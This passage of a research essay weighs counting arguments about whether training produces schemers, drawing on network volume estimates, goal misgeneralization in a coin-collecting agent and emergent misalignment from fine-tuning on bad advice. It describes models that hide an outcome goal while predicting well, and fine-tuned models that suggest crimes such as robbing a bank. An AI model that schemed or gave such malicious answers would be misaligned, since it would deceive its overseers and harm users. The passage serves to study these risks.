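No one yet knows whether a network's matching volume corresponds to the length of a program. Bushnaq guesses that a learner using programs could predict about as well as one using a given kind of network, though its programs would need extra length to describe the network's architecture. He thinks the converse is false in general, because some families of functions cannot imitate a computer. It might hold for transformers that write out their reasoning, but he found this harder to prove than he expected. So Hubinger's program lengths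 cannot yet substitute for volumes in an actual language model.

### What volume leaves out

Training could favour the smaller of two classes of networks. If class A occupies 2^50 times the volume of class B, but SGD's average probability density is 2^60 times as high in B as in A, training is about 1,000 times as likely to produce a network in B. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* found close agreement between SGD and random sampling for small classifiers, but nobody has measured this density ratio for networks with goals.

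Scherlis and Belrose doubt that SGD acts as a Bayesian sampler, partly because in a simple model of training, the weights settle exponentially faster along steep directions than along shallow ones. This gives the wrong distribution within a region, but they find it more plausible that the odds of training ending in one region rather than another follow the regions' volumes. They also suggest that Adam and similar optimizers partly undo the advantage of large regions, because these optimizers adjust their steps to how strongly each weight affects the network's output. Developers of large language models generally use such optimizers.

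A local estimate also covers only one region, and a class may have many. Some of these regions are copies that differ only in the order of their hidden units. Any two networks with the same architecture have nearly the same number of copies, so that number should cancel in a comparison, but the number of different goals does not. In the example based on Hubinger's formula, each outcome goal had about a millionth of the prediction goal's weight, but together the outcome goals outweighed it by 1,024 to one. A local comparison of volumes would give only the first figure.

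### Comparing a predictor with a schemer

To compare the two kinds of goal, researchers would need two networks with the same architecture and nearly identical loss, one with a prediction goal and one with an outcome goal. They would probably have to produce these goals by additional training, as with the POSER models. Any difference in volume might then come from that training rather than from the goals.

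Researchers would also have to define the regions so that each contains only one kind of network. Both kinds make the same predictions on ordinary text, so a region based on those predictions could include both. For example, it might be possible to change a schemer's weights gradually until a stored habit of predicting well replaces the reasoning that led to it. If the predictions stayed the same throughout, the KL divergence would not reflect the change. Researchers would need to include inputs on which the two kinds behave differently, such as convincing evidence that training is over, or test for the goal inside each network they sample.

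Current methods are far from precise enough. A difference of 100 bits would matter a lot, but it is less than one part in ten million of the 1.2 billion bits that Scherlis and Belrose estimated for a very small language model. They suggest combining the wandering method with a series of noise levels, which would be much slower but might give volumes accurate enough to check the faster estimates.

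Their most relevant proposal is to measure volume among starting weights instead of final ones. The share of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour is almost exactly the probability that training produces it, so this measurement would already account for SGD's biases. Researchers would still need to cover all the separate groups of starting weights that lead to each kind of goal, and to recognize the goal once training had produced it.

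## Two ways of generalizing from the same data, compared in one model

Nobody has yet produced a matched pair of language models, one with a prediction goal and the other with an outcome goal. But researchers have studied simpler cases in which two ways of behaving fit the same training data and differ on other inputs. In one case, they trained the same model both ways and compared the results.

### An agent that learned to go right

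Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the kind of coin-collecting agent that Hubinger mentioned in his talk. The agent starts at the left of a video-game level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

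Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable to check whether the agent had learned to run to the wall or simply to go right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

An agent that ignores the coin still bumps into it fairly often. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of test levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

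Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, and more randomization helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, replicated the original failure and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 percent of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere. A maze required more variation, as an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading there until Langosco and colleagues spread the cheese over quite a large area.

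### Bad medical advice, or bad advice in general

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training models on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when they asked it for ways to make money quickly.

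A model trained on bad answers about one subject could fit the data by giving bad answers only on that subject or by giving them in general. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) set out to produce both kinds of model and compare them in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice produced the general kind, which gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general questions.

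The narrow kind was harder to get. Adding good advice on other subjects did not work well, because the model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad. Diluting the bad advice to one part in twelve removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time. So the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects:

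loss = cross-entropy on bad medical advice + c × KL divergence from the original model on other subjects

Here c sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. With weaker penalties, the model could look narrow, but its general misalignment reappeared when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made.

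### Loss, size and stability

Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions in three versions of the experiment, all of which changed a single layer of a 48-layer model. One version added a fixed vector to the layer's activations. The other two used LoRA adapters, which change a weight matrix by adding the product of two much smaller matrices. They ran three tests:

- **Loss and norm.** The norm is the overall size of the changes. They scaled each solution up and down and measured its loss on the bad medical advice. The narrow solution typically needed a larger norm to do its best, and even then its loss was higher than the general solution's.
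- **Noise.** They replaced the trained changes x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random and perpendicular to x. At ε = 0.1, this keeps 99.5 percent of x and adds a tenth of y. The narrow solution's loss rose faster in every version.
- **Further training.** When they removed the penalty and continued training from the narrow solution, the model became generally misaligned. Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made it narrow, as one would expect from a strong push in that direction.

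The norm and noise tests are related to local volume, which is roughly the size of the region around a solution times the height of the initial weights' bell curve at that solution. A smaller norm means a greater height, and resistance to noise suggests a larger region. Suppose the curve has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the general solution has a norm of 10 while the narrow one has a norm of 12. The curve is then e^((144 − 100)/2) = e^22, or about 3.6 billion, times as high at the general solution. The norms are invented, and fine-tuning does not start from a random draw, but the example shows how a modest difference in norm could outweigh a large number of narrow solutions.

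Theoretical work gives other reasons to take the norm seriously. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, relates the smallest norm a network needs to perform a task to the length of the shortest program that performs it. Stability is harder to interpret, because memorizing solutions with a large norm can also be stable under gradient descent, as *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) finds in a task where networks can either memorize or generalize. In that task, weight decay selects the generalizing solution because its norm is smaller. The solution that training selects may therefore be robust to noise without being selected for that reason.

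### Why being bad in general fits better

The general solution surprisingly had the lower loss, even though both kinds of model only needed to give bad medical advice. One of the researchers suggested in the comments that this is because a narrow model has to detect that a question is medical before it gives a bad answer. If it sometimes fails to, it assigns a very low probability to the bad answer in the data, which greatly increases the cross-entropy loss.

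Suppose a general model always gives a key word of the bad answer a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. A narrow model does the same on 99 percent of questions but gives the word a probability of 1/1,024 on the rest, for a loss of 10 bits. Its average loss is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.09 bits. So even a rare failure adds more to the average loss than many small improvements would remove.

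A commenter doubted that a language model would often fail to recognize a medical question, and suggested that training might reach a good version of a simpler policy sooner. Another pointed out that GPT-4o had written the bad advice under a short instruction to be subtly misaligned. Learning to behave as if under that instruction all the time may be easier than learning to do so only for medical questions. The researcher had offered the explanation tentatively and said they still did not know why the general solution was more stable.

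### Replications and conflicting results

Several groups have confirmed that models trained on bad advice in one subject can give misaligned answers on others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of prompts on other subjects, respectively. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning-rate schedule while training a model on risky financial advice. They found no run that fitted the data as well as the others but showed markedly less general misalignment.

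Training on insecure code produces the effect less reliably. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open models showed it in both runs. They also note that Betley and colleagues got about 20 percent misaligned answers on eight questions picked because they gave interesting results, but only 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

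In the runs where insecure code caused general misalignment, models had learned an average of 93 percent of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. Ordinary training can therefore pass through a fairly narrow solution, and stopping early preserves it. With medical advice, by contrast, all 12 models became misaligned, on average less than 40 percent of the way through, and Schreiber and Goldstein could not avoid this while keeping 90 percent of what the model had learned. How hard it is to keep a model's learning narrow thus seems to depend on the task.

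Whether a model learns a conditional or an unconditional solution also depends on what the training prompts have in common. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three models only on bad medical advice, but ended each question with a request to put the answer between two tags. The models gave misaligned answers to 12.2 to 22.8 percent of general questions with this request, and to at most 1 percent without it. They learned this distinction without any penalty or examples of good advice. In Soligo and colleagues' data, every question was medical, which could also have served as a condition, but the model's behavior mostly didn't depend on it. So models don't always prefer unconditional solutions, even when the training data is very similar.

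### A general character trait

Wang and colleagues think the general solution is easy to learn because the model already represents it. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into separate features, on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. One feature, which they call a "toxic persona", became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, so it does not depend on undoing that training.

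Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that the model simply takes on an evil character. They measured how close the original model's activations for each prompt were to its activations for the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the data drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer with the strongest correlation, so individual answers are probably less predictable. Models instructed to act evil showed no consistent pattern.

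Li and colleagues also tried to remove misalignment from a model trained on medical advice by removing a direction from its activations. Removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced its misalignment rate from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, but removing a direction taken from a model trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28 percent. If there is a shared trait, it does not take the same form in every model.

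Some of the measured misalignment may have more ordinary causes. *Position* (2026) found that training on unusual but harmless preferences in art and music led to misalignment in 5.88 percent of coherent answers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw a misaligned model recover after only 40 good examples, but most of this effect disappeared when they made the good and bad answers equally long. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, conclude that the cause of the broad generalization is still unsettled, partly because each explanation is based on different data and models.

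### What the two sides can take from this

Critics of counting arguments can cite the moved coins as a case where the intended behavior was not improbable, even though many others were compatible with good performance in training. Suppose an agent could go for either the coin or the right-hand end in each of 1,000 new layouts, whatever it did in training. There would be 2^1,000 ways to behave, and only one would always go for the coin. Yet a few random placements of the coin were enough to produce an agent that usually went for it.

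Defenders of counting arguments can point to the original agent, whose developers rewarded exactly what they wanted and still got something else. This happened because the coin was always at the right-hand end of their levels. Changing the levels corrected the problem because going right then earned less, but more varied text would not make a schemer score worse than an honest predictor.

The experiments on bad advice are also evidence against weighting every possibility equally. A model that gives bad medical advice could also give bad advice on any combination of ten other subjects, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities. Equal weights would give a probability of about 0.1 percent to bad advice on all ten and the same to bad advice on none, and would usually predict an arbitrary mixture. Actual models spread the bad advice widely but unevenly, in a pattern that depends on their existing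 representations and on the data.

A defender who weights goals by simplicity can accept all this and add that training preferred a solution nobody intended. It is unclear whether the same preference would favour a schemer, whose behaviour depends on context, like the narrow solution's, but whose goal does not. The experiments do not test this case, because neither solution involves a model that reasons that performing well will serve its hidden goal.

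### From fine-tuning to pretraining

These results are only weak evidence about pretraining. Langosco and colleagues trained their agent by reinforcement learning and say they did not demonstrate a learned optimizer. In the advice experiments, researchers made small changes to a model that had already finished pretraining. Neither set of experiments showed that a model did well in training as a means to an outcome goal. The generally misaligned models gave bad answers openly, during training and afterwards.

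The general solution may also have required little change to the model only because pretraining had already formed the representations it relies on. A single added vector can make a model broadly malicious if the model has learned from its training text what malicious people are like. A network has no such representation at the start of pretraining, but later it may have many, including representations of people with long-term plans. This gives some support to the worry that SGD could repurpose them.

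But the training data in the two situations reward different things. When every example contains bad advice, making the model malicious everywhere lowers the loss. A pretraining corpus contains text by people with different characters and aims, so a network whose predictions all reflected one character would predict the others badly. A network with an outcome goal could avoid these bad predictions only by keeping the goal out of its predictions, as a schemer would.
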